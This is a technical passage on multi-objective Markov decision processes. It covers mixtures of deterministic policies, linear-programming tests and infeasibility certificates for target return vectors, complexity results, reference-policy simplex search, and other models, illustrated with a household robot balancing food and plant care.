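With d returns, a start mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic policies can reach any point in the return polytope, even though there may be millions of such policies. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, a basic result about convex sets.

Write the target as v = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_N v_N, where the vᵢ are return vectors of deterministic policies and the weights are positive and sum to 1. If N > d + 1, there are numbers cᵢ, not all zero, such that

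Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ cᵢ = 0

because these are only d + 1 linear equations in N unknowns. Replace each λᵢ by λᵢ − tcᵢ and increase t from 0. The mixture still has the return vector v and the weights still sum to 1. Some cᵢ are positive, so at some point a weight reaches zero and its policy drops out. Repeating this leaves at most d + 1 policies.

If the target v is on the boundary of the achievable set, d policies are enough. For some nonzero weight vector w, v maximizes the weighted sum w·v over the set, so every policy in the mixture must attain the same maximum. This makes one of the d + 1 equations redundant, so policies can be removed from the mixture until d remain.

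For the robot, d = 2, so it never needs more than three policies. The target (1, 1) needs only two because it lies on a segment between two deterministic return vectors. The target (1, 0.5) lies on no such segment, so it needs three. One such mixture uses (cook, back) with probability 1/6, (cook, water) with probability 1/4 and (out, back) with probability 7/12. The bound of d + 1 can't be lowered in general, because if an agent has one state and d + 1 actions whose return vectors are the corners of a simplex, a target in the interior needs all of them.

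If the target lies in a simplex whose d + 1 corners are known return vectors, solving d + 1 linear equations gives the weights. Dima and colleagues use simplices inside the sets of achievable vectors to plan for targets, and update the target as the agent moves. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) extends the bound of d + 1 policies to a broad class of infinite models.

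The corresponding bound for stationary policies is that some policy reaches the target with at most d extra actions. The measures with return vector v form the fibre of v, which is a polytope because it is the occupancy polytope restricted by the d equations Rμ = v. Let x be a vertex of this fibre, with n positive entries and k visited states. The counting proof for vertices of the occupancy polytope still applies, except that a direction e must now satisfy the d equations Re = 0 as well as the k flow equations. Therefore, n ≤ k + d.

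On the boundary this bound also falls by one, to d − 1. Moving from x in either direction along a line that satisfies the flow equations can't raise the weighted return w·Rμ above its maximum, so the weighted return is constant along that line. One of the d return equations is therefore redundant.

The splitting algorithm splits an occupancy measure with at most d extra actions into at most d + 1 deterministic policies, which gives the bound on the number of policies again. These policies can also be listed so that successive ones differ in one state, if the list may include policies of weight 0.

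The reverse doesn't hold, because a start mixture of two policies can have many extra actions. If the two policies visit the same 20 states and differ in every one, the stationary policy with the same occupancy measure as the mixture randomises in all 20. With two returns, another policy reaches the same return vector with at most two extra actions, but it generally has a different occupancy measure.

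In *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), Feinberg and Shwartz proved the bound for constrained problems, in which an agent maximises one return while keeping M others above given limits. If any policy meets the limits, some optimal stationary policy needs at most M extra actions. This is the boundary case with d = M + 1 returns, because at an interior point the agent could still increase the return it maximises. The result also covers models with countably many states.

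A stationary policy with one extra action may still have to randomise infinitely often. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore also construct an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary from some step onward. Before that step, its choices can depend on time as well as on the state. Randomisation and dependence on time each add at most M actions in total.

For constrained problems, *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012) proposes computing an optimal randomised policy first and then splitting it. Luo and Pappas apply Carathéodory's theorem to problems where a user's satisfaction depends nonlinearly on K long-run average costs. If lowering any one cost always improves satisfaction, some start mixture of at most K deterministic policies is optimal.

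A start mixture can also be much shorter to write down than its matching stationary policy. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the agent plays one of several Markov chains at each step while the others stay in their current states. A priority rule ranks all the states of all the chains and always plays the chain whose current state ranks highest. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2012) shows that with W constraints, a start mixture of W + 1 priority rules is optimal. With ten chains of ten states each, a priority rule ranks 100 states, but a stationary policy has to specify what to do in each of 10 billion combinations of states.

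### Why the best average of action probabilities is hard to find

Sometimes an agent is restricted to a few base policies, for example because experts have approved them as safe. In *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs*, Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2019) study how to find the best policy that averages the action probabilities of m given policies, using the same weights in every state. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any weights keep the expected cost below a given limit.

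The proof starts from a graph with m vertices and the question of whether it has j vertices with no edges between them. Finding such an independent set is a classic NP-hard problem. The MDP has a base policy for each vertex, and only the agent's first two choices matter:

- At the first step, following policy i takes the agent to a state for vertex i.
- At the second step, following policy k takes it to a state with cost 1 if k = i or the graph has an edge between k and i. Otherwise, the agent pays nothing.

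An agent that averages the action probabilities draws i and k independently with the same weights w. It is penalized with probability wᵀ(I + G)w, where I is the identity matrix and G has a 1 for each pair of neighbouring vertices and a 0 elsewhere. If the agent spreads its weight evenly over an independent set of j vertices, it is penalized only when it draws the same vertex twice, which happens with probability 1/j. A theorem by Motzkin and Straus implies that no weights give a probability below 1/α, where α is the size of the largest independent set. So the agent can reduce its probability of being penalized to 1/j exactly when the graph has an independent set of size j.

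Reaching a target exactly is just as hard in this class. Each base policy alone incurs the cost with probability 1. As the weights vary, the probability of incurring the cost takes every value between its minimum and 1, so the agent can achieve exactly 1/j if and only if the minimum is at most 1/j.

A start mixture avoids this difficulty because the agent draws only once, so i and k are always the same and the agent receives the reward with probability 1, whatever the weights are. In general, the expected return of a start mixture is Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ, which is linear in the weights, with no products such as wᵢwₖ. To maximise a single return, the agent only needs to pick the best of the m base policies. To reach a target vector v, it has to find non-negative weights λᵢ that sum to 1 and satisfy Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ = v, which is a linear program with m unknowns.

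The easier problem has a smaller set of solutions. A start mixture can never have a lower expected cost than the best base policy, but an average of action probabilities can, as the graph example shows. Banijamali and colleagues also describe a queue with a slow service policy and a fast one. Averaging their action probabilities gives a wide range of service rates. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a stationary policy that is close to the slow policy when the queue is long and to the fast policy when it is short. This follows from the conversion formula, because the slow policy makes nearly all the visits to long queues and the fast policy makes nearly all the visits to short ones.

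Their own algorithm also combines occupancy measures, but it allows negative weights, so the result may not be the occupancy measure of any policy. To obtain a policy, it sets negative entries to zero and then divides each entry by the total for its state. This policy is provably close to the best average of action probabilities if the base policies' occupancy measures overlap enough. It can also be better than every base policy.

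## Testing whether a target is achievable

The robot's owner can draw the pentagon of achievable return vectors and check whether a target lies inside it. In a larger world, the return polytope may have too many corners to list, but testing a single target doesn't require them. A target z is achievable exactly when some occupancy measure μ satisfies Rμ = z, and the occupancy measures are the non-negative solutions of the flow equations. The test is therefore a linear program with nothing to maximise. It consists of finding numbers μ(s, a) such that

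- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a
- Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a) for every state s′
- Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) r(s, a) = z

There is one unknown per state-action pair and one equation per state and per metric, so the robot's test has five unknowns and four equations. For the target (2, 1), the solutions form a line segment with these two ends:

| Cook | Herbs | Out | Water | Back | Policy |
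|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | kitchen: cook 1/3, herbs 2/3; garden: back |
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | kitchen: cook 6/7, out 1/7; garden: water 3/5, back 2/5 |

As before, dividing each entry by the total for its state gives the policy. Both policies have an expected return of exactly (2, 1). If the owner prefers one to the other, a linear objective can select between them. For example, minimising time in the garden selects the first.

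The same test works for a convex target set described by linear inequalities. Substituting v = Rμ turns each inequality on the return vector v into an inequality on μ. The earlier instruction to buy 10 pieces of fruit for at most 10 euros becomes four linear conditions on μ, one of them an equation. If the owner instead lists the corners z₁, …, zₘ of the target set, the program gains m unknowns, the non-negative weights θ₁, …, θₘ, which must sum to 1 and satisfy Rμ = θ₁z₁ + … + θₘzₘ.

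*Linear Programming Methods* points out that constraints are harder to add to dynamic programming, where they require Lagrange multipliers. These multipliers weight the constrained quantities, and the planner has to find them as well as the policy.

### Proving that a target is out of reach

A solution μ proves that a target z is achievable, and anyone can check it by substituting it into the equations. An equally simple proof that z is not achievable is a set of weights w, one per metric, for which w·z is greater than the weighted return w·v of every policy.

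Such weights exist whenever z lies outside the return polytope. Let p be the point of the polytope closest to z, and let w = z − p. For any achievable v, the segment from p to v stays inside the polytope, so moving from p towards v can't bring us closer to z. Hence w·(v − p) ≤ 0, so w·v ≤ w·p. Since w·z = w·p + |w|², which is greater than w·p, w·z is greater than w·v for every achievable v.

Suppose the owner asks for 2.5 units of each metric. The closest achievable point to (2.5, 2.5) is (2, 2), so w points in the direction (1, 1). To check these weights, we solve the ordinary MDP whose reward is food plus plant care. Its best expected return is 4, the bound already found for the pentagon. The target's returns sum to 5, so no policy achieves it.

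Testing each metric separately would have missed this. The robot can achieve 2.5 units of food, but then plant care is at most 1. It can also achieve 2.5 units of plant care, but then food is at most 1.5.

The proof can even include the solution of the ordinary MDP, so that nobody has to solve it again. In this form, it consists of the weights w and a number V(s) for each state such that

- V(s) ≥ w·r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state and action
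- Σₛ p₀(s) V(s) < w·z

For the robot, V = 4 in both places. The first condition is then 4 ≥ 2 + 1/2 × 4 for cooking, tending herbs and watering, and 4 ≥ 1/2 × 4 for the two walks. The second is 4 < 5, so both hold. If some μ solved the test, the earlier bound from Bellman's inequalities would give Σₛ p₀(s) V(s) ≥ w·z, which contradicts the second condition. Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that exactly one of the two proofs exists, μ or the pair (V, w). Many linear-programming solvers can output (V, w) when they find no solution.

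An exact target can also be unachievable because it is too low, and showing this requires at least one negative weight. For the robot that can't go out, food and plant care sum to at least 3. With w = (−1, −1), the target (1, 1) has a weighted value of −2, but the highest weighted value any policy can achieve is −3. If the owner sets only minimum requirements, non-negative weights are enough.

A weight vector w rules out a target set when the smallest value of w·z over the set exceeds the best weighted return. Suppose the owner wants at least 2.2 units of food and at least as much plant care as food. Every point in this set has a sum of at least 4.4, which exceeds the best weighted return for w = (1, 1), so this w rules out the whole set.

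The owner may also want to know how far to lower an unachievable target. A similar linear program finds the smallest t for which some μ brings every entry of Rμ within t of the corresponding entry of z. For z = (2.5, 2.5), the smallest t is 0.5, with Rμ = (2, 2). By duality, this t equals the largest value of w·z minus the best weighted return, over all weight vectors w whose entries' absolute values sum to 1. Here w = (1/2, 1/2) gives 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

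### The cost of the test

For an MDP with 20 states, two actions per state and two metrics, the test has only 40 unknowns and 22 equations, regardless of how many vertices the polytopes have.

Khachiyan's ellipsoid method (1979) and Karmarkar's interior point method (1984) were the first polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming, according to *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026). For an MDP with a single reward, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) gives a running time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and bits. The target test adds only d equations, so it also runs in polynomial time.

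These bounds are *weakly polynomial*, meaning the number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of digits in the input. For instance, the target (2 + 10⁻ᵏ, 2) is just outside the pentagon for every k, and the bound on the number of operations increases with k. A *strongly polynomial* algorithm has a bound on the number of operations that is polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, however long they are. For ordinary computers, Dadush and colleagues also require that the numbers in intermediate steps don't become too long.

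For a single reward and a fixed discount factor γ, Yinyu Ye found a strongly polynomial interior point method in *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem* (2002). It takes on the order of n⁴(log 1/(1 − γ) + log n) arithmetic operations for a problem of size n. In *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011), Ye proved that two much older methods, the simplex method and policy iteration, are also strongly polynomial, with better bounds. Policy iteration repeatedly evaluates a policy and switches to better actions wherever it finds them. For MDPs with deterministic transitions, Post and Ye removed the restriction to a fixed discount factor.

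Ye's bounds apply to checking proposed weights w, because this only requires solving an ordinary MDP. They don't directly apply to finding μ or w. Dadush and colleagues place discounted MDPs in a class of linear programs whose corner solutions have nonzero entries within a limited range. For the robot, the nonzero entries at the corners of the occupancy polytope are between 0.5 and 1.5. A target equation can force an entry to be much smaller. For example, to achieve (3 − ε, 2ε) with a small ε > 0, the robot has to water for exactly ε discounted steps.

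Whether linear programming in general has a strongly polynomial algorithm was a famous open problem, which Stephen Smale included in a list of challenges for the 21st century. Dadush and colleagues still described it as open on 20 October 2026. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a paper with such an algorithm on 24 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the algorithm is deterministic and the key claims have been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

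Because the target test is a linear program, it now has a strongly polynomial algorithm for any number of metrics and any discount factor. For the targets (2 + 10⁻ᵏ, 2), the bound on the number of operations is the same for every k, although each operation still takes longer when the numbers have more digits. This improves the worst-case guarantee but doesn't imply that the new algorithm is faster than existing solvers on typical problems.

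OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that the number of edges needed to get from one corner of a polytope to another is at most polynomial in its dimension and number of sides. Huiberts concludes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that a simplex method visiting only exact corners can't run in polynomial time on every linear program.

Occupancy polytopes don't have this problem, because changing the action in one state at a time connects any two corners by at most as many edges as there are states. This argument doesn't extend to the fibre of a target, where policies usually have to randomise. Huiberts still expects little practical effect. The smallest polytope in the construction has a dimension of about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹, and practical simplex solvers slightly perturb the bounds or costs instead of following exact corners.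 Simplex methods with perturbed bounds provably run in polynomial time.

Covering all states at once also makes the linear program harder to use in practice. *Linear Programming Methods* describes the value-function version as impractical for large state and action spaces, even with techniques designed for large problems.

### A simplex of reference policies

Dima and colleagues avoid the large linear program by using d + 1 deterministic reference policies whose return vectors are the corners of a simplex containing the target. The d + 1 bound on start mixtures guarantees that such policies exist for every achievable target.

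The policies (out, back), (cook, back) and (out, water), with expected returns (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), suffice for the robot's target (1, 1). The start mixture from the previous section gives each of these policies weight 1/3 and achieves the target. Dima and colleagues instead use the weights to update the target in each new state, which leaves the agent more choice of actions.

From a kitchen start, the three policies have expected returns of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), so the robot's target there is their average, (4/3, 2/3). From a garden start, the returns are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4), and the target is (2/3, 4/3). The two targets average to (1, 1), as they should. The agent updates its target the same way after each action. The averaging works in the robot's world and in the undiscounted environments.

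In each state, the agent can choose one candidate action freely. It then picks up to d + 1 balancing actions, one in the direction of each corner of the simplex. A small linear program finds probabilities that keep the average on target while giving the freely chosen action as much probability as possible.

If the target is a set, the agent shifts it and, if necessary, shrinks it to fit inside the simplex. Cutting off the parts outside the simplex would preserve more of the set, but it could add as many as d + 1 new sides at every step, so Dima and colleagues expect it to take more computation.

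### Searching for the reference policies

The search starts from an achievable point x in the target set and a random direction. Each round has three steps:

1. Construct a deterministic policy by working backwards from the final states. In each state, choose the action whose expected future total, minus a share of x, has the smallest angle to the current direction. The share is the approximate fraction of the run that is still to come.
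2. Once there are at least d + 1 policies, use a linear program to check whether x is in the convex hull of their return vectors. If it is, the solver returns d + 1 policies whose simplex contains x, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, take the unit vectors that point from each return vector found so far to x, and use their average as the next direction.

The third step directs the search to the side of x where it has found too few points. We can't construct the robot's policies backwards, because it can return to earlier states. But there are only six policies, so we can compare the angles directly. Let x = (1, 1) and let the first direction be (1, 0), towards more food. The best match is (cook, back), at (3, 0). The direction from there to x is (−2, 1), and its best match is (out, water), at (0, 3). The direction from that point to x is (1, −2). The next search direction is the average of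 the unit vectors along (−2, 1) and (1, −2), which points from x straight to (out, back), at (0, 0). The three return vectors form a triangle around x, so the search ends after three tries, the fewest possible.

Dima and colleagues could not prove a bound on the number of tries, but they calculated what to expect if the policies were random. Suppose each new return vector lies in a uniformly random direction from x. The search fails to enclose x as long as all the points lie on one side of some hyperplane through x. By a theorem that Wendel published in 1962, the probability of this after k tries is

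2¹⁻ᵏ [ C(k − 1, 0) + C(k − 1, 1) + … + C(k − 1, d − 1) ]

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. This is also the probability that k − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. The number of tries therefore has the same distribution as 1 plus the number of tosses needed to get d heads. Each head takes two tosses on average, so the expected number of tries is 2d + 1, or 5 for two metrics.

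Dima and colleagues also tested the search itself on random trees with 10 time steps. Each state had two actions, each action had two possible successors, and every step changed each metric by a random amount between 0 and 1. The target was 5 for every metric. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from 1 to 8, and the average number of tries was always below 2d + 1. They regard two actions per state as a kind of worst case, because there are then few ways to aim a policy in the required direction.

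In another respect the test was easy, because the target is near the middle of the achievable set. The average change per step is 1/2, so a typical policy has a total near 5 on every metric. The assumption of uniformly random directions is plausible there but fails near the boundary, where most policies lie on one side of the target. For the robot's target (1.9, 2), every suitable triangle must include (cook, water). Random draws from the six policies would take six tries on average just to find that policy, and in a large world the policy needed could be one of millions.

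### What the simplex gains and what it misses

A tree in these experiments has 349,525 states in which the agent acts. Testing exactly whether a target is achievable would require solving a linear program with 699,050 unknowns and more than 349,525 equations. Constructing one reference policy takes a single backward pass through about 1.4 million combinations of state, action and successor. During the run, the agent solves linear programs only for the states it visits. These programs are small, and their size doesn't depend on the number of states in the tree.

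When the transition probabilities are unknown, reinforcement learning could also supply the reference policies, but Dima and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that this works, for a single metric. They compare their approach with an earlier learning method for convex target sets, which appears to need up to the order of 1/ε² learning passes to get within ε of the set. If the number of tries grows only in proportion to d, their approach could need far fewer passes.

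The main disadvantage of a fixed simplex is that it usually covers only part of the return polytope. The pentagon has an area of 6.5, but the robot's triangle has an area of 4.5, and no triangle inside the pentagon is larger. The robot's triangle excludes every achievable target whose food and plant care sum to more than 3, such as (2, 1.5). To cover that target, the owner would have to run a separate search for another triangle, such as the one with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (2, 2). With a single metric, the simplex covers every achievable target because it is the interval between the lowest and highest achievable returns.

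The search also can't show that a target is unachievable. It starts from an achievable point x, and Dima and colleagues only briefly suggest finding one by binary search. If x is not achievable, no set of policies encloses it, and the search never ends. Even after many failed attempts, the owner can't tell whether the target is unachievable or the right policies are hard to find. The search also depends on the units of the metrics, because changing from euros to cents changes the angles, whereas the exact test gives the same answer in any units.

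Separating weights can prove that a target x is unachievable. If x lies outside the hull of the list of return vectors found so far, a small linear program gives weights w for which w·x is greater than w·v for every return vector v in the list. The next step is to solve the ordinary MDP with these weights. If the best weighted return is less than w·x, then x is unachievable. Otherwise, the optimal deterministic policy is new, and its return vector joins the list. The procedure always ends because there are finitely many deterministic policies.

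When the search starts from the robot's triangle, the weights w = (1, 1) separate both (2.5, 2.5) and (1.9, 2) from the points found so far. The best weighted return is 4, so (2.5, 2.5), whose weighted value is 5, is unachievable. The weighted value of (1.9, 2) is 3.9, so the search continues for that target. Two policies tie for the optimum of 4. If the solver returns (cook, water), the enlarged hull contains the target. If it returns (herbs, water), one more round with the weights (3, 2) finds (cook, water). Each round requires solving only one ordinary MDP and one small linear program, but if the polytope has many corners near the target, the search may take far more than 2d + 1 rounds.

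## Models in which the set changes shape or needs other policies

In a finite MDP with discounted rewards, the achievable return vectors form a polytope, and randomised stationary policies can achieve every vector in it. The set is therefore convex, has finitely many corners and is *closed*, meaning it contains every point its members come arbitrarily close to. In other models, these properties can fail individually.

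Convexity is the hardest to lose. As long as the agent may use start mixtures, it can achieve any weighted average of two achievable vectors. The other properties depend on the model:

| Model | Finitely many corners | Closed | Stationary policies suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run averages, finitely many states | yes | yes | not always |
| Undiscounted totals, finitely many states, finite expected run length | yes | not always | yes |
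| Payoffs that depend on the whole run | not always | not always | not always |
| Discounted totals, infinitely many states | not always | not always | yes |

### Long-run averages

When a run never ends and nothing is discounted, the natural occupancy measure is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on each state-action pair. A *recurrent class* is a set of states that the process never leaves once inside and in which it keeps returning to every state. If every stationary policy produces only one recurrent class, the possible shares form a polytope, and stationary policies can achieve every point in it. Luo and Pappas's results on average costs rely on this assumption.

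The robot's world violates the assumption, because a robot that always cooks in the kitchen and always waters in the garden stays wherever it starts. Suppose that the robot always starts in the kitchen and can't tend herbs, and that its owner wants it to cook on half of all steps and water on the other half, for an average reward of (1, 1) per step. If a stationary policy never sends the robot out, the robot only cooks. If the policy sometimes sends it out but never back, the robot ends up watering forever. If the policy sometimes sends it out and sometimes back, the robot spends a positive share of its time walking. So no stationary policy meets the target, but a fair lottery between the policies (cook, water) and (out, water) does.

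Stationary policies can come arbitrarily close. If the robot leaves each place with probability 0.001 per step, its average reward is (0.999, 0.999). Let c and w be the desired shares of cooking and watering, with c + w < 1, and let f = (1 − c − w)/2. Going out with probability f/(c + f) and going back with probability f/(w + f) produces these shares. Stationary policies therefore achieve every point in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), except the points strictly between (2, 0) and (0, 2).

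In *Achieving target state-action frequencies in multichain average-reward Markov decision processes*, Krass and Vrieze (2002) construct a policy for any feasible vector of long-run shares. It follows one stationary policy, then switches permanently to another at a random time. For the robot, the two policies can be (out, water) and (cook, water). With probability 1/2 the robot switches before its first step and cooks forever. Otherwise it goes out to the garden on its first step, then switches and waters forever.

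Krass and Vrieze also show that a stationary policy is enough if we add certain states and actions to the model. For the robot, we can add a copy of the kitchen where the only action is to cook, and an action that leads there from the original kitchen. A stationary policy then chooses between this new action and going out with probability 1/2 each, and always waters in the garden. The robot doesn't need to remember that it decided to stay, because it is in the copy only if it did.

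Testing a target also takes more equations than before. Let x(s, a) be the long-run shares. They sum to 1, and the share of time in each state equals the inflow from all states:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

These equations don't mention the start. Even if the robot could never leave the kitchen, they would allow it to water forever. The linear program for several recurrent classes therefore has further non-negative unknowns y(s, a) and one more equation per state:

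Σₐ x(s′, a) + Σₐ y(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) y(s, a)

When the target is half cooking and half watering, the kitchen equation reduces to y(out) = 1/2 + y(back). One solution is y(out) = 1/2 and y(back) = 0, which matches the half a walk the robot makes on average before it settles. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) credits Kallenberg with the foundations of constrained control in such models. The paper looks for policies within a given subset of the stationary ones, so the gap between stationary and general policies matters there.

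The robot that switches once meets the target only in expectation, since each run consists almost entirely of cooking or almost entirely of watering. The robot can do better by cooking for one step and watering for one step, then cooking for two and watering for two, and so on, walking in between. The walks take up a vanishing share of the time, so the shares of cooking and watering both approach 1/2 in every run. *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) generalizes this to finite models that are *weakly communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The paper proves that in these models, every point of a certain polytope is the limit of the state-action frequencies in the run itself under some policy.

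### Undiscounted totals

When undiscounted totals can be infinite, stationary policies can fail even with a single state. Suppose a robot can ring a bell or wait at each step, forever, and its owner wants exactly one ring. A stationary policy either never rings the bell or rings it infinitely often. Ringing once and then always waiting meets the target, but the robot has to remember that it has rung.

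Any policy with finite expected run length again has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. Let x be the original policy's occupancy measure, let π be the stationary policy obtained by dividing each entry of x by the total for its state, and let y be the occupancy measure of π. Both x and y satisfy the flow equations of π, and y is the smallest non-negative solution, so d = x − y has no negative entries. Subtracting the equations cancels the start term and gives d(s′) = Σₛ d(s) P_π(s, s′). Since d has a finite total, it can be positive only in recurrent classes of π. But π uses the same actions as the original policy, so if the original policy entered such a class, it could never leave, and its expected run length would be infinite. Therefore d = 0, and π has occupancy measure x.

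The set of returns may still fail to be closed. Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen, where it can go out to the garden or dock at its charger, which ends the run. In the garden it can water or go back. The two returns are the number of waterings and the number of walks to the garden. For any w ≥ 0 and o > 0, the robot achieves w expected waterings and o expected walks by going out with probability o/(1 + o) and going back with probability o/(w + o). For example, it can average one watering and 0.001 walks by walking to the garden rarely and watering 1,000 times per walk on average. But it can't average one watering and no walks, because it can only water in the garden.

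The only corner of this set is (0, 0), which the robot reaches by docking immediately. The other deterministic policies never dock, so their occupancy measures are infinite. Choosing a deterministic policy at random at the start therefore cannot achieve an average of one watering and one walk, although a randomised stationary policy can.

Piunovskiy and Zhang allow some policies to have infinite measures and prove that every corner of the set of finite measures still comes from a deterministic policy. They also consider an agent that minimises one non-negative cost while keeping J others below given limits. If policies with infinite measures are not optimal and some mild conditions hold, a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies is optimal. The docking robot example shows that this result doesn't hold when the limits are replaced by exact targets.

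The occupancy measures again form a polytope if the MDP has finitely many states and is *absorbing*. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2019), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, call an MDP absorbing if one finite bound on the expected run length holds for all policies. Checking the bound for deterministic policies is enough. Every policy in an absorbing MDP has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. A discounted MDP is the special case in which the run ends with a fixed probability at each step.

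When there are infinitely many states, stationary policies can also fail to match the occupancy measure of a policy that visits every state finitely often. Suppose an agent starts at position 0 on the positions 0, 1, 2, … and moves one place left or right at each step, but only right from 0. It walks back and forth between 0 and 1 until it has crossed to the right 2 times, then between 1 and 2 until it has crossed to the right 4 times, and so on, doubling the number each time. From position n it moves right 2ⁿ⁺¹ times and left 2ⁿ − 1 times in total.

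A stationary policy with the same measure would have to move right from each position n ≥ 1 with probability 2ⁿ⁺¹/(3·2ⁿ − 1), which is more than 2/3. An agent drifting right that strongly would visit each position at most 3 times on average, but the original agent visits position 10 exactly 3,071 times. The uniqueness argument for finite run lengths doesn't apply, because the agent walks forever. The original agent's measure is the stationary policy's measure plus an extra solution that comes in from infinity, like the one on the integers in the section on flow equations.

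An agent that knows both its state and the time doesn't have this problem. Derman and Strauch's rule copies the state-action probabilities at each step separately, so it also preserves their undiscounted sum. The handbook chapter *Total Reward Criteria* cites the rule in this form for a given start state.

### Payoffs that depend on the whole run

Some metrics are not sums of per-step rewards. Main and Randour give the example of a commuter who can cycle to work or take a train that a strike often delays. The commuter cares about the chance of arriving within 40 time units and the expected travel time. One option is to try the train a few times and then cycle, which requires remembering the number of attempts. No policy without randomisation gives both a chance above 90% of being on time and an expected travel time below 27. A start mixture of two policies, always trying the train and trying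 it twice before cycling, achieves both.

The paper's main theorem doesn't require the set of achievable vectors to be a polytope, as it is in this example. If every policy has a finite expected payoff on each of the d metrics, the agent can obtain any achievable vector exactly with a start mixture of at most d + 1 non-randomised policies, and can match or exceed it with a mixture of at most d. These policies may need memory.

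The proof uses *lexicographic* order, which ranks vectors by their first entry and uses later entries only to break ties. For any policy, some non-randomised policy is at least as good in this order, because a randomised policy's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of non-randomised policies, and an average can't be better than everything it averages.

Take an achievable vector q. If q is on the relative boundary of the set, it maximises some weighted sum of the metrics that is not constant on the set, so we keep only the vectors that tie with it. We repeat this until q is in the relative interior of the remaining set. The mixtures in this remaining set come arbitrarily close to each of its points. Otherwise, for some point p in it, a further weighted sum would be higher at p than at every mixture in it. But if we use that sum as the last tie-breaker, some non-randomised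 policy is at least as good as p, and a single policy is itself a mixture. Since the mixtures form a convex subset that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the remaining set, they include its whole relative interior, and therefore q.

The set can have infinitely many corners even if both metrics are ordinary discounted totals, as long as their discount factors differ. In an example by Main and Randour, the discount factor is 3/4 for the first reward and 1/2 for the second. The agent earns one unit of the second reward per step until it switches permanently to earning one unit of the first per step, and it gets one extra unit of the first at the start. Switching after 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps gives (5, 0), (4, 1), (3.25, 1.5) or (2.6875, 1.75), and never switching gives (1, 2). A different first move gives (0, 2). All these points are corners, meaning that none is an average of other achievable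 points.

The agent must count to r to reach the corner for switching after r steps, and randomising can't replace the counting. With two discount factors, a policy has two occupancy measures, and a stationary policy that matches one of them usually doesn't match the other. Unusually for a corner, (1, 2) is never the only maximum of a weighted sum. It scores at least as high as every switching time only if the weight on the first reward is zero or negative, and then (0, 2) scores at least as high as (1, 2).

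In another example from the same paper, the achievable set is not closed. Both rewards have discount factor 3/4. The agent earns one unit of the first reward per step while it waits and one unit of the second per step after it leaves. The first reward counts only if the agent eventually leaves. Leaving after ℓ steps gives (4 − 4(3/4)^ℓ, 4(3/4)^ℓ), which approaches (4, 0) as ℓ grows. Waiting forever gives (0, 0), so (4, 0) is not achievable.

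The set's only corners are (0, 0) and (0, 4), so no mixture of them earns any of the first reward. The agent can still achieve (2, 2) exactly by leaving after 2 steps with probability 5/9 and after 3 steps with probability 4/9. So the set is the convex hull of the non-randomised policies' vectors, as the theorem requires, but not of its corners. Main and Randour prove that the set is closed if the payoffs are continuous and their squares have finite expectations under every policy. A payoff is continuous if runs that agree for long enough have nearly equal payoffs. Discounted totals meet both conditions.

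When an expected payoff can be infinite, finite mixtures of policies may only approximate a vector. Suppose one payoff is the chance that the agent ever leaves, and the other is the undiscounted number of steps it waits. For each r = 0, 1, 2, …, let the agent wait 2ʳ steps with probability 1/2ʳ⁺¹ and then leave. It leaves with probability 1, and every r adds 1/2 to the expected wait, so its vector is (1, ∞). A mixture of finitely many non-randomised policies cannot achieve this vector, because either all its waits are finite, which makes the expected wait finite, or it has a positive chance of never leaving. But it can approximate the vector by leaving with probability 1 after an arbitrarily long finite expected wait. Main and Randour prove that such approximations, with at most d + 1 policies, exist whenever all expected payoffs are well defined.

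### Infinitely many states

A finite-state MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so they can't reach every point of a return polytope with more than one point. Deterministic policies can sometimes reach every achievable point when there is a continuum of states. Feinberg and Piunovskiy call an MDP *atomless* if no single state has positive probability, either as the first state or as the next state after any action. They prove that deterministic policies reach every achievable return vector in an atomless discounted MDP with bounded rewards.

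A policy can use the exact state instead of a coin toss. Suppose a robot measures the soil's dryness x, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and then decides once whether to water. Watering earns 1 unit of plant care and uses x litres. If the robot waters with probability 1/2 regardless of x, it averages 1/2 unit of plant care and 1/4 litre. Watering exactly when x is below 1/2 gives the same average plant care but uses only 1/8 litre on average. Watering exactly when x is between 1/4 and 3/4 matches both averages without randomisation.

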